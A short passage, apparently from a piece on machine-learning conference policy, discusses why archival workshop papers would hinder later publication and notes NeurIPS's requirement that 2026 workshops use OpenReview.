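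Making workshop papers archival would make it harder for authors to show unfinished or negative results and publish a better version later. Google's staff did this with their checklist, as did Saurabh Garg and colleagues with their method for estimating accuracy from unlabeled data, which they presented at the 2021 workshop before it appeared at ICLR. As a partial solution, NeurIPS requires 2026 workshops that accept papers to handle submissions through OpenReview, a public reviewing site, although the organizers still decide whether to make the accepted papers available there.
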